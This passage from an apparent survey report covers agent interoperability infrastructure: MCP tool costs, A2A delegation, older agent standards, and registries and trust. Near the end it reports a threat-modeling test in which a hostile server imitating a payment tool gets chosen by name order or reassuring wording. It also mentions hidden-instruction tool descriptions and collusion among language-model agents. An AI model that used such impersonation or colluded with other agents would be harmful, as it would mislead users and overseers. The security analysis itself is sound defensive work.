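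The 65% share for actions is based on server downloads, so it doesn't measure how much of what agents do is action. Stein had no download counts for individual tools, so he counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server has twenty tools for clicking and typing and two for reading, each download adds twenty to the action count and two to the perception count, even if the agent only reads pages.

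Across the whole collection, 28% of servers and 36% of tools showed signs of AI assistance. Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if its project contained any one of several traces in its first month, such as a coding agent named as co-author or a configuration file for one. A configuration file shows only that somebody set up a coding agent, which may have written little of the server. But many developers leave no trace of using AI, and Stein considers the figures an underestimate.

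If most new servers now involve some AI help, better models are probably part of the reason MCP has grown so fast. This makes it harder to separate how much models and infrastructure each improved agents, because some of the infrastructure was built with the help of models. The use of AI to build servers also fits Klein and Wieczorek's expectation that agents will write connectors. Stein points out that agents may eventually build tools as they need them without publishing them, and his method would then stop working.

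Downloads measure installation, not whether an agent called a tool or whether the call helped. They also leave out copies that a company stores internally, ready-made connectors in products such as Claude, and remote servers, which need no installation and which the July 2026 version was designed for. Stein suggests that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Software and other IT tools make up 67% of the tools he found, and servers devoted mainly to them receive 90% of downloads. In Smithery's counts of actual use for part of 2025, which include remote servers, the IT share was about 80%.

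Other evidence of use comes from companies with an interest in MCP's success. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 servers in Claude's directory, used by millions of people every day. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, said in the July announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries it receives each month. That figure covers one company, but it counts work done by agents rather than installed packages.

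### The cost of tool descriptions

Each tool description takes up space in the model's context, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gave the example of an agent connected to five common services, including GitHub and the messaging service Slack. The descriptions of their 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the user asks for anything. In its own work, Anthropic had seen tool descriptions reach 134,000 tokens, about two-thirds of a 200,000-token context window.

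The example averages roughly 950 tokens per tool. At that rate, descriptions of every tool in Stein's collection would take about 170 million tokens. An agent can in principle have access to that many tools, but some mechanism has to select the few whose descriptions go into the model's context.

Long tool lists also lead to mistakes. Anthropic says the most common failures are wrong tool choices and incorrect arguments, especially when tools have similar names. According to its documentation, *Tool search tool*, Claude's choices become significantly worse at 30 to 50 tools. MCP does little about this by itself. It requires a freshness period for tool lists and recommends a stable order, which makes repeated use more efficient but doesn't shorten the descriptions. It also recommends adding a prefix when tools from different servers share a name, but leaves this to the host.

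One remedy is tool search, in which the harness hides most tool descriptions and gives the model a search function that takes about 500 tokens. When the model needs to do something on GitHub, for example, it searches for the relevant tools and loads only three to five descriptions. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this reduces the text loaded from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

Anthropic tested tool search on two of its 2025 models, using internal MCP evaluations with large collections of tools:

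| Model | All descriptions loaded | With tool search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% |

Each row compares the same model with the same tools. Showing Opus 4 fewer tool descriptions at a time was enough to raise its score by 25 percentage points, close to what Opus 4.5 scored without tool search. Opus 4.5 gained only 8.6 points, partly because it had less room to improve. Tool search removed about half of Opus 4's failures and about two-fifths of Opus 4.5's.

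If "depends more" means "explains more of the variance", the choice of model accounts for about 59% of the variance among these four scores, tool search for 33%, and the interaction between them for 8%. A different pair of models would give different shares. Tool search is a change to the harness, so the result doesn't show how much MCP itself contributed. Anthropic does not report the number of tasks or the uncertainty in the scores, and it sells the feature it was testing.

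Another remedy is to let the model write a short program that calls the tools. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into the sales software Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the whole transcript passes through the model twice, once when the agent reads it and once when it writes it out. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens. A program can copy the transcript directly, without passing it through the model. The agent can also load only the tool descriptions it needs, which by Anthropic's calculation reduces 150,000 tokens to 2,000.

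The 98.7% reduction is an illustration. When Anthropic measured a similar feature on complex research tasks, average token use fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. The developer also needs a secure place to run model-written code, with limits and monitoring.

A model that has found the right tool may still not know how to fill in the arguments, and neither remedy helps with that. For example, an input schema can require a date without specifying whether the service expects "2026-11-06" or "6 November 2026". Anthropic's solution is to add a few sample calls to the tool's description, which raised accuracy from 72% to 90% in its internal tests of complicated arguments. The samples make the description longer, so they reduce the savings from tool search.

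### When access helps

Anthropic's tests compare ways of presenting tools to a model that already has access to them. Testing whether access itself helps requires giving the same model the same tasks with and without MCP. *Help or Hurdle* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tests the common assumption that MCP improves performance. It evaluates six commercial models with 30 sets of MCP tools, using 160 prompts and 25 existing datasets on knowledge, reasoning and programming. The evaluation took around 20,000 model calls and cost more than $6,000.

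Their framework separately measures four things: whether a model uses tools without being told to, whether it follows instructions to use them, whether its answers improve, and how much extra computation it needs. They conclude that the results challenge common assumptions about how effective MCP is. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle tools better, as the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 suggests.

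The result of such a test depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Suppose an agent faces 100 questions, of which 20 require recent filings and 80 are answerable from the model's training. Without tools, it gets none of the 20 and 75% of the 80, for a total of 60. With tools, it gets 70% of the 20, but the extra text lowers its success on the other 80 to 70%. The total rises to 70, even though the agent has become worse at most of the questions. If only 5 of the 100 questions needed filings, the same tools would lower the total slightly, from about 71 to 70. With these invented numbers, tools raise the total only when more than about 7% of the questions need outside data.

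A dataset on reasoning or general knowledge may contain few questions that need outside data, so it can show the distraction and miss most of the benefit. A test with only live database queries would have the opposite bias. Tasks that need outside data matter more to aggregate competence than their share of existing datasets suggests, because better reasoning alone doesn't let a model read a filing published after its training ended.

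Even there, the gain comes from access to the database, and a custom connector would let the agent answer the same 20 questions. MCP makes access easy enough that developers connect databases they would otherwise have left out, but a test that supplies all the connections in advance cannot measure that benefit. MCP may also save little effort for some work. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, wrote that he had stopped using MCP with coding agents because they could do the same jobs more effectively with ordinary command-line programs and code libraries.

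## Connecting agents to each other: Agent2Agent and its predecessors

Agent2Agent (A2A) is the main current standard for handing work to another agent, which, unlike a database, may decide how to do the job, ask questions about it, or refuse it. Researchers developed similar standards in the 1990s, long before agents contained language models. Those standards covered much of what A2A covers and some things it leaves out, but they found little commercial use.

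### The standards of the 1990s

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a research programme that the US defence research agency ARPA and other bodies sponsored in the early 1990s. *KQML as an agent communication language* (Finin, Labrou and Mayfield, 1995) explains that programs need a way to send messages, a common language for the content, and a common understanding of that language's terms.

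The programme had a separate solution for each need. KQML handled the exchange, a logical notation called KIF expressed the content, and shared ontologies defined the terms. An ontology in this sense is a formal list of the concepts in some field and the relations between them. A KQML question about a company's revenue might have looked like this:

```
(ask-one
  :sender      report-agent
  :receiver    filings-agent
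  :reply-with  q7
  :language    KIF
  :ontology    company-accounts
  :content     (revenue acme 1995-Q2 ?amount))
```

The first word, `ask-one`, is a performative, which marks the message as a question rather than a statement. The idea comes from speech act theory, which treats saying something as a kind of action. The receiver has to understand the last line, but programs that only pass the message along don't. The `ontology` line identifies the definition of "revenue" the receiver should use.

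KQML also had facilitators, special agents that kept lists of names and services, forwarded messages, and matched agents that needed a service with agents that offered it. Finin and colleagues already noted that with a common format, n knowledge languages need 2n translators instead of n × (n − 1).

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) began in 1996 as a Swiss non-profit body, and its members included Hewlett-Packard, IBM, BT, Sun and Fujitsu. Its Agent Communication Language (FIPA ACL) had performatives much like KQML's, and FIPA's rules for agent platforms covered directories of agents and services. Several platforms adopted the standards, but FIPA never gained the commercial support it had hoped for. It dissolved in 2005, and a committee of the engineering association IEEE took its place.

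### Why commercial use never followed

Nwana and Ndumu, who both worked at BT and took part in FIPA, gave a gloomy assessment of the field in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* (1999). One of their examples of a useful task, which closely resembles the financial report, was to summarise the recent results of six competitors from internet sources while spending no more than £400 on access fees. They knew of virtually no agent that could do it, and of hardly any multi-agent systems in use. One exception was ARCHON, which linked existing expert systems. OASIS, an air-traffic system, reached field tests at Sydney airport, but the experiment ended, partly because of older software and politics.

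Some researchers disputed that agents had failed. Hendler (2007), in *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, saw much research but few real-world implementations. McBurney and Luck (2007), in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!*, replied that agent technologies were pervasive. Both could be right, because a company can use agent techniques throughout its own software without its agents dealing with another company's. The standards were most useful for interactions between agents from organizations with no prior relationship, and such interactions remained rare.

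One explanation is that the agents were too weak. A program could receive a request about the "first leg" of a journey, but it couldn't tell what the phrase meant unless it recognised that the sender was planning a trip. Much online information was in web pages laid out for people, and an agent that had learned to read a page had to learn again when the layout changed. Dignum and Dignum (2020), in *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!*, add that researchers made little progress on agents that could work out how, when and why to join a system somebody else had built. Developers usually wrote all the agents from scratch to fit together, so there was little need for a public standard.

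The other explanation is that the standards required too much agreement in advance. Nwana and Ndumu thought researchers were making adequate progress on reasoning and coordination but identified the shared ontology as perhaps the main obstacle. Somebody had to define terms such as "journey leg", "fare" and "airline" before agents could exchange their first message, and the right definitions depended on the task. Another problem was that the performatives had vague meanings, and BT's demonstrations often needed only a few of them.

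Labrou and Finin, in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, tried to make KQML's performatives precise by linking them to the "cognitive" states of an agent, such as its beliefs. Nwana and Ndumu doubted that formal definitions would help, since few developers were experts in the logic involved. They also asked how anyone could test whether a product conformed to FIPA's standard, which is hard because a tester can see an agent's messages but not its beliefs.

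These explanations overlap. The standards needed so many definitions because the agents couldn't work out meaning from context. A person doesn't need an ontology to understand "first leg" in a travel request, and a current language model usually doesn't either. The web suggests that a lighter standard can spread when the readers are capable. Its page format didn't define what the text meant, and readers worked it out for themselves. Nwana and Ndumu wondered whether it would be better to standardise only the procedures for working together, which is close to what A2A does.

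Poor tools probably also contributed. Dignum and Dignum blame the lack of an agent platform that people outside the research community could easily use. With better tools, the standards might have spread further even though the agents were weak.

The case shows that message standards, ontologies and directories are not enough without capable agents. If each step in the ten-step chain succeeded half the time, the chain would produce a good report only about once in a thousand attempts, even with perfect hand-offs. The case doesn't show how much infrastructure adds once agents are capable, because no one in the 1990s could run capable agents on KQML. It also doesn't show that better models alone explain the revival. Between the two attempts, the web gained far more services that software can use, and A2A dropped the requirement for a shared ontology.

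### An A2A delegation, step by step

Suppose the report agent needs a statistical analysis of Acme's debt. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes how such an exchange works in the current version. The report agent first reads the analysis agent's Agent Card, which is normally at a fixed path on the provider's website. A short made-up card might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Accounts Analyst",
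  "description": "Statistical analysis of company accounts",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "analyst.example:443",
      "protocolBinding": "GRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "text/csv"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "text/csv"],
  "skills": [
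    {
      "id": "debt-analysis",
      "name": "Debt analysis",
      "description": "Analyses trends in a company's debt",
      "tags": ["finance", "statistics"],
      "examples": ["How fast is this company's debt growing?"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The report agent uses `skills` to decide whether to send the work. Since the provider writes the `skills` section, Ghumare compares its examples to product copy. `supportedInterfaces` lists the agent's addresses in order of preference, with the message format and A2A version for each, and the client uses the first one it can. The card can also carry a signature and state how to authenticate. This card doesn't include a price or any evidence that the analysis will be correct.

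The report agent then sends a message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data. It might write a short request and attach a table of Acme's debts. As A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* explains, the analysis agent can reply with a single message, which ends the exchange, or open a task. A task has an identifier that both sides use from then on, and a separate context identifier groups related tasks. The task then moves through a set of states:

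| State | What it could mean here | What the report agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted or working | The analysis is waiting or under way | Wait, or ask to cancel |
| Input required | The analysis agent has a question | Answer it |
| Authorisation required | The work needs a permission | Obtain the permission |
| Completed | The analysis is ready | Use the results |
| Failed | The work went wrong | Start a new task or look elsewhere |
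| Cancelled | The work stopped early | Start a new task if necessary |
| Rejected | The analysis agent declined the work | Find another agent |

An analysis may take seconds or days. By default, the report agent's call stays open until the task ends or the analysis agent needs something from the report agent. Ghumare warns that this works for a five-second answer but not for twenty minutes of research, and that it probably explains many timeouts. The report agent can instead ask for an immediate reply, then check on the task periodically, receive live updates over an open connection, or supply an address where the analysis agent can send notices. Notices suit the longest jobs because the report agent doesn't have to stay connected, but it must be ready to receive the same notice twice.

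The results arrive as artifacts, such as a table of debt ratios and a written commentary. Once the task has ended, it accepts no more messages. If the report agent needs another ratio, it starts a new task and can reuse the context identifier so that the analysis agent can link the request to the same company.

The report agent has no access to the analysis agent's model, tools, memory or plan. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists this as a design principle called opaque execution. The analysis agent has only the information the report agent sends, which may not include who will read the report or what the other sources contain. Opaque execution makes it easier for companies to connect agents without revealing how they work, but it also makes results harder to check. If a debt ratio looks wrong, the report agent can request an explanation from the analysis agent,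 but A2A gives it no way to inspect the calculation.

### Delegating a task and calling a tool

The report agent calls the filings database through MCP by naming a function and supplying arguments that fit the function's schema. When it delegates to the analysis agent through A2A, it describes the required result and leaves the method to that agent, which may call several MCP servers of its own. The analysis agent can ask whether "debt" includes leases, refuse the task because it doesn't cover banks, or take two days to finish.

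An MCP tool can also ask for input before it finishes, and the Tasks extension supports long jobs, so the main remaining difference between calling a tool and delegating to an agent is how much discretion the recipient has. To call a tool, the report agent has to know which operation it needs. It can delegate a task knowing only what result it needs and how to explain it.

Delegation can therefore supply knowledge that the report agent lacks, in this case about statistics. But it requires more of both models, because the analysis agent has to recognize when a request is unclear and the report agent has to answer a question that nobody anticipated. A simple program with no model can call a well-described tool, but it would struggle with an open-ended conversation about how to treat leases.

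### Version 1.0, a merger and a decentralised alternative

Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, two months after launching it. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), a rival standard, merged into A2A that August, so developers are less likely to need two sets of adapters. The name ACP still causes confusion because different protocols share those initials. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists three of them.

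Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out on 12 March 2026. It lets an agent offer the same service in several message formats, lets clients and servers agree on a version, and lets one server keep several customers separate. It also changed many details, and Ghumare writes that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields. A client that doesn't state its version is treated as a version 0.3 client, so an agent that supports only 1.0 will reject it. A provider can avoid this by listing both versions in the card, but must then maintain both.

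A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation only in August 2026, whereas MCP had been there since December 2025. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes this as a transfer from the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio into its foundation for agentic AI. The transfer is easy to confuse with A2A's original donation to the Linux Foundation, and even specialist papers get the dates wrong. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026), for example, dates the donation to 2026.

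The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is more decentralised. Its agents have decentralised identifiers, a kind of name standardised by the web body W3C that an owner can control without a central registry. Other agents can use the identifier to find a public key and verify who sent a message. A2A doesn't need a central registry either, because any provider can publish a card on its own website, but an agent's identity in A2A normally depends on the provider's web address.

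ANP agents describe themselves in JSON-LD, a form of JSON that can link terms to published definitions. The description lists the actions other agents can call, the inputs and outputs, and the rules for human authorisation. This brings back some of the shared vocabulary that KQML relied on, but a linked definition helps only if both agents use it the same way.

### Supporters and actual use

More than 50 organisations supported A2A in April 2025, and more than 150 did a year later, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Over the same year, the number of programming languages with an official developer kit grew from one to five, and A2A's main code repository passed 22,000 stars on GitHub. These figures don't measure use. A company can support a standard without running any agents on it, and the announcement doesn't include counts of agents, tasks or messages.

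The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) makes the most specific claims. It reports that Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside apps, and that Tencent is connecting WeChat to phone assistants so that the assistants can start messages and calls. Google, Microsoft and Amazon support A2A agents in their cloud services. Phone assistants could generate an enormous amount of traffic, but the foundation gives no figures for how often people use these systems.

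Interviews in TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards* suggest that many companies do not need A2A yet. The consultancy Emerton Data uses MCP heavily but A2A very little so far, because it automates one process at a time for its clients. Matthias Zieger of the software company Digital.ai says large companies are still looking for single use cases. Both expect agents to work together more in future.

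There appears to be no public study of A2A comparable to Stein's work on MCP downloads. Such a study would be difficult because A2A agents usually run as remote services that their clients never install. On the evidence available, A2A has probably contributed little to the improvement in AI systems' combined competence so far, although it could contribute more once companies have several agents worth connecting.

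### How a valid message can fail

Yuan and colleagues divide communication into three layers. The communication layer delivers the message, the syntactic layer gives it a form both sides can read, and the semantic layer makes sure both sides understand it the same way. Their example is a request to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask which Springfield, but software may pick one without asking.

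An assessment of 18 protocols, based mostly on official specifications, found that most handle the delivery and form of messages much better than their meaning. MCP received no credit for the three semantic features: clarification, shared context and verification. A2A did better than most, with full credit for the first two and partial credit for verification. The ratings describe what the designs contain and don't measure how often agents misunderstand each other.

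The financial report shows how a misunderstanding can pass unnoticed. The report agent asks the analysis agent how fast Acme's debt grew last year. The analysis agent counts only loans and bonds, which rose from $200 million to $216 million, and returns 8%. The report's figures for other companies also include leases. By that definition, Acme's debt rose from $300 million to $360 million, or 20%. The task still moves from "submitted" to "working" to "completed", and the artifact contains a number, as expected. The report therefore ranks Acme as more cautious than it is.

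A2A does give the analysis agent a standard way to ask about leases, through the "input required" state, but it leaves the agent's model to notice first that "debt" is ambiguous. This helps to explain an apparent inconsistency in the survey, which gives A2A full credit for clarification but also argues that neither MCP nor A2A specifies how agents should negotiate meaning.

The Linux Foundation's announcement is similarly inconsistent. It credits A2A with a "common semantic model", but also quotes a Cisco engineer, Luca Muscariello, who calls A2A the "syntactic layer" and hopes for richer semantics later. Muscariello's description fits the debt example better.

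Developers can reduce such errors by defining terms in advance, telling agents to ask more questions, or checking the results. Yuan and colleagues warn that developers often do this in prompts and custom code, which creates hidden maintenance work. A2A saves developers from building a separate connection for each pair of agents, but if every pair needs its own glossary, they still have to define terms pair by pair.

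A shared glossary would avoid this, and an industry could publish one through A2A's extension mechanism. The glossary would again be an ontology, but probably a smaller one than KQML's users needed, because it would only have to define terms that capable agents still interpret differently, not words like "company" or "year".

### Group decisions

In delegation, one agent asks and another answers. Kang and Diponegoro examine a harder case, in which several agents must reach a decision together under agreed rules. They derive six requirements from organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems, and standards for companies, then check whether each protocol's specification includes them.

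| Requirement | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership: admitting and removing participants | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Deliberation: structured challenge and response | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Voting | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Recording dissent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Escalation to a person under set conditions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
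| Audit: a tamper-evident record of the decision | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |

They also examined ERC-8004, a draft standard for registries of agents on the Ethereum blockchain, and found no voting, dissent or escalation there either. In their example, five agents decide whether a system's design meets compliance rules, and a security agent disagrees with the majority. A2A could carry the objection in a message, but it doesn't require the final decision to include it. One company's software might preserve the objection and another's might drop it, and both would comply with A2A.

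Kang and Diponegoro rate escalation strictly. An agent can already ask for human input through MCP or A2A, but they count this as escalation only if the protocol defines when a decision must go to a person. Their partial credit for MCP's audit features relies partly on sessions, which the July 2026 version removed. Their credit for ACP is also doubtful, because they describe it as a negotiation language with typed performatives in the FIPA tradition, while Yuan and colleagues find no explicit support for clarification in IBM's version.

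It is unclear whether these features belong in a protocol. The web's basic protocols contain no voting rules, and people still hold votes on websites. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that developers can build governance on top of existing protocols, but they argue that a standard would let different companies' agents and audit tools apply the same rules without each application reinventing them. A2A extensions could provide this, but Kang and Diponegoro found none that did.

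They also cite an experiment in which a governance system reduced collusion among language-model agents from 50% to 5.6%. This suggests that rules for groups of agents can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that those rules have to be part of A2A or MCP.

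## Finding and trusting other agents: registries, identity and reputation

Before the report agent can send its question about Acme's debt to an analysis agent, somebody has to find such an agent and decide whether to trust it. A registry is a searchable list of agents or tool servers that helps with finding one. Identity concerns whether the agent belongs to whoever it claims as its owner. Reputation is evidence from past work of how well it does the job. An agent called Accounts Analyst could appear in a registry and really belong to the accounting firm named on its card, but still get most debt ratios wrong.

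### How a lookup works

Model Context Protocol (2025) launched the official MCP Registry, a central list of servers, as a preview in September 2025. The registry stores publishers' descriptions of their servers, not the code. Suppose the company behind the filings database wants a listing. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, it must first prove that it controls a GitHub account or a web domain, which determines the server's name. Only the owner of `filings.example` can publish names that begin with `example.filings/`. The company then uploads a file with the description and either a web address or the package to install.

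The registry's maintainers intend applications to search marketplaces, which copy this list and add their own ratings or selection, rather than query the list directly. The Model Context Protocol project leaves security scanning to these marketplaces and to the package registries that hold the code, although its maintainers can remove spam and malicious entries by hand. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a faulty ownership check in older versions of the project's registry let publishers claim some packages they did not control.

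The report agent can find an Agent Card without a central list, but only if it already has the provider's web domain. ANP's decentralised identifiers let it check that the other agent holds the right private key but, like Agent Cards, they don't help it find an analyst it has no record of.

AGNTCY, an open-source project under the Linux Foundation, is building a directory that agents can search by skill and that many organisations run together. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes a two-stage lookup. A search for a skill such as "statistical analysis" returns the identifiers of matching records, and a second lookup finds the servers that store them. The system derives each identifier from the record's contents, so an altered record no longer matches its identifier. In July, *Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello and Polic, 2026) put the design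 forward as an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the internet standards body IETF. AGNTCY's *Agent Directory Service* page invites organisations to join a testbed but does not give the number of agents listed.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) builds on web domains. *ANS v2* (2026), an April Internet-Draft, proposes names such as `ans://v1.0.0.analyst.example` and a public log of registrations that would expose later tampering. The domain seller GoDaddy runs a registry based on ANS. NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project, keeps its central index small. *Beyond DNS* explains that each entry points to a separate description, called AgentFacts, which can change often and be verified cryptographically by other agents. Operators can already publish to the index by filling in a form, according to a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), but the index's link to existing web domains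 is still a proposal.

| System | What the searcher starts with | What someone has verified |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | A search term, usually in a marketplace | The publisher controls the account or domain in the name |
| Agent Card | The provider's web address | The card comes from that website, and any signature is valid |
| Decentralised identifier | The identifier | The agent holds the matching private key |
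| AGNTCY directory | A skill | The record is intact and its signature is valid |
| ANS | A name or domain | The operator controls the domain |
| NANDA | An entry in the index | The signatures on the AgentFacts are valid |

None of these checks measures how well an agent does its work.

The MCP Registry grew from 16,548 servers to 24,135 in the 39 days to 22 August 2026, according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* still labels it a preview, and the April 2026 charter of the group responsible for it (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets no date for the final version of the registry's programming interface.

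HOL's *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports 104,504 agents across 15 registries in March 2026, but HOL runs the index it is counting, so the figure is not independent. The total also includes 16,510 entries from PulseMCP, a directory of MCP servers, so many of these "agents" are tools. Marketplaces overlap only partly. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compared three that list MCP servers and found 862 servers on all three, while 3,494 appeared only on MCP.so.

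### What a signature proves

A provider can sign its Agent Card with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the card has not changed since signing. If the key belongs to a known domain, the signature also shows that whoever controls the domain's key approved the card.

The claims on the card can still be false. A company that has never analysed a balance sheet can sign a card that advertises debt analysis, and a fraudster can register a domain that resembles an accounting firm's name and sign a card for that domain. Similarly, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) find in *InterSAGE* that the certificates behind secure web connections tie a key to a domain name but don't identify who built the agent, what code it runs or who authorised it. *ANS v2* adds that a certificate can stay valid after the operator replaces the code an auditor examined.

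Servers in the MCP Registry often change while keeping the same name. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers. About 41% had at some point changed a description or destination without changing any identifier, and 370 (4.2% of all the servers) had moved their remote service to a different host. Most of these moves are probably routine, as Kraishan acknowledges, but MCP doesn't notify clients that already have the server installed when one happens. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so a publisher can change what a tool does without the change appearing there.

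The 41% figure probably overstates the problem. Nine-tenths of those servers had rewritten a description, perhaps just to make it clearer, and the figure excludes servers with only one version. About 15% of all 21,643 servers in Kraishan's census had changed their description. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed the registry for 89 days and found that 8.6% did.

### When buyers cannot see quality

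In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones offer what an average car is worth. Some owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale and therefore the price buyers will offer.

Suppose a correct debt analysis is worth $5 to the report's publisher. Good analysis agents are right 90% of the time and cost $3 per job to run, while poor ones are right 40% of the time and cost $1. Their cards look equally impressive. If half of the agents are good, an analysis has a 65% chance of being right, so a buyer will pay up to $3.25, which is enough to cover a good agent's costs. If poor agents join until fewer than 40% are good, buyers will pay less than $3 and the good agents will leave. Buyers are left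 with agents that are right 40% of the time, even though they would have paid up to $4.50 for a good one.

The MCP Registry contains many entries that don't work. Afsar randomly sampled 400 of its npm servers that run on the user's own machine and tried to start each one once. Of these, 48.8% completed the opening exchange, 37.5% failed to complete it, 13.3% needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable. Some of the failures may have been temporary. Remote servers can also disappear quickly. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 193 of 464 internet-facing servers were unreachable about three days after an earlier test had confirmed them.

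These results don't establish that poor servers drove out good ones. Many public MCP servers are free, so falling prices can't drive their authors away, and a snapshot can't show which servers have left. A simpler explanation for the poor servers is that publishing one takes almost no money or effort and nobody has to maintain it.

A larger registry lowers average results only if agents choose badly from it. Suppose a registry lists 10 good and 10 poor analysts, and an agent that chooses at random gets a correct analysis 65% of the time. Adding 20 more poor analysts lowers that rate to 52.5%, but an agent that could recognise the good ones would be unaffected.

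### How agents choose from a list

In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) tested how selection can go wrong when a legitimate payment provider's server and a hostile server offer a tool with the same name. A client made 100 choices under each condition. When it took the first match, it chose the hostile server every time that server came first and never when it came second. When it scored the descriptions instead, it chose the hostile server in all 100 trials if that server's description included reassuring words. With identical descriptions and ties broken at random, it chose the hostile server 52 times.

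The rules largely guaranteed these results. The client was a script rather than a language model, so the test doesn't measure how far wording or position would sway a model. It does show that MCP leaves the choice to the client. A careful host could avoid this failure by accepting payment tools only from a server the user has approved. It can do this because it has a separate client for each server, so it knows where every tool comes from.

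Choosing also becomes harder as the list grows, even if every description is honest. The median server that Afsar could start offers eight tools, so five typical servers are enough to reach the 30 to 50 tools at which Claude chooses significantly worse. Tool search helps, but Anthropic's tests don't show how well it would choose from 24,000 servers, about half of which might not start.

Benchmarks can also contain fewer distinct tools than their record counts suggest. Afsar found that 69% of the tool records in version 4 of BFCL, a test of function calling, were exact repeats, compared with 0.4% among the tools of working MCP servers. A benchmark may have good reasons to reuse tools across tasks, but its record count is then a poor guide to how well a model would choose from a registry of the same size.

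### What checking costs

In the enlarged list of 10 good and 30 poor analysts, the buyer could give candidates a test job and hire the first one that passes. The hired agent would be right about 61% of the time instead of 52.5%, and finding it would take roughly two tests on average. Requiring each candidate to pass twice would raise accuracy to 71% but take nearly five tests on average.

Such checks can use up much of what the connection standards save. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, cutting the coordination cost from $4 to $1 raised the number of completed tasks from 100 to 400 with the weaker model. If screening unfamiliar agents adds $1.50 per task, that number falls to 250. Screening would have to raise the agents' success rate by 15 percentage points to make up the difference.

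Buyers also have to check for security problems, which an ordinary test job may not reveal. Anbiaee and colleagues identify twelve risks in setting up, running and updating agents. These include weak identity checks, names that others can imitate, permissions that last longer than necessary, and updates whose origin nobody verifies. They rate MCP and Agora, a protocol in which agents negotiate their own message formats, as the riskiest. A2A gets mostly medium ratings, and ANP generally does better because it ties its identifiers to cryptographic keys. No protocol has a low rating for every risk.

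The ratings are expert judgements based on the protocols' designs, not on recorded incidents, and some depend on how people deploy the protocols. For example, Anbiaee and colleagues treat Agent Cards as unsigned, although A2A 1.0 allows signatures. They also fault MCP for not enforcing unique names, but the official registry ties names to accounts and domains.

The weaknesses Kraishan found came mostly from ordinary carelessness. An automated scan of the code of 14,353 servers flagged 9.6% for exposing a network service without adequate protection, or an estimated 6.8% after correcting for false alarms. The scan found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions for the model, a much-discussed attack, although it could have missed disguised ones. Safer default settings in the software that developers use to build servers would fix many of these problems without extra work for buyers.

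### Curation, certification and track records

Buyers can share test results instead of each testing every agent. If a marketplace tests each agent five times and a thousand buyers use the results, each buyer's share of the testing is tiny. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* documentation describes how organisations can run their own selective lists and add ratings, usage statistics or security audits. A company can also keep an internal directory, such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) describes as combining a directory with access policies.

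Some evidence suggests that selection helps. Afsar also tried 24 hand-picked, well-known servers, and 16 (67%) started, compared with 49% of the random sample. With so few servers, the gap could be partly due to chance. Tools in the selected set were also more likely to carry safety hints, such as whether a tool can delete data, but publishers write those hints themselves. Neither result shows that agents complete more tasks when they use a selected list.

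Selection also reduces what agents can reach. Anthropic's directory for Claude lists over 950 servers, about 4% as many as the official registry. Claude's users lose nothing if an omitted server is broken, but some omitted servers may be the only working connection to a specialised database. A strict list could therefore make agents more reliable while narrowing the range of tasks they can do.

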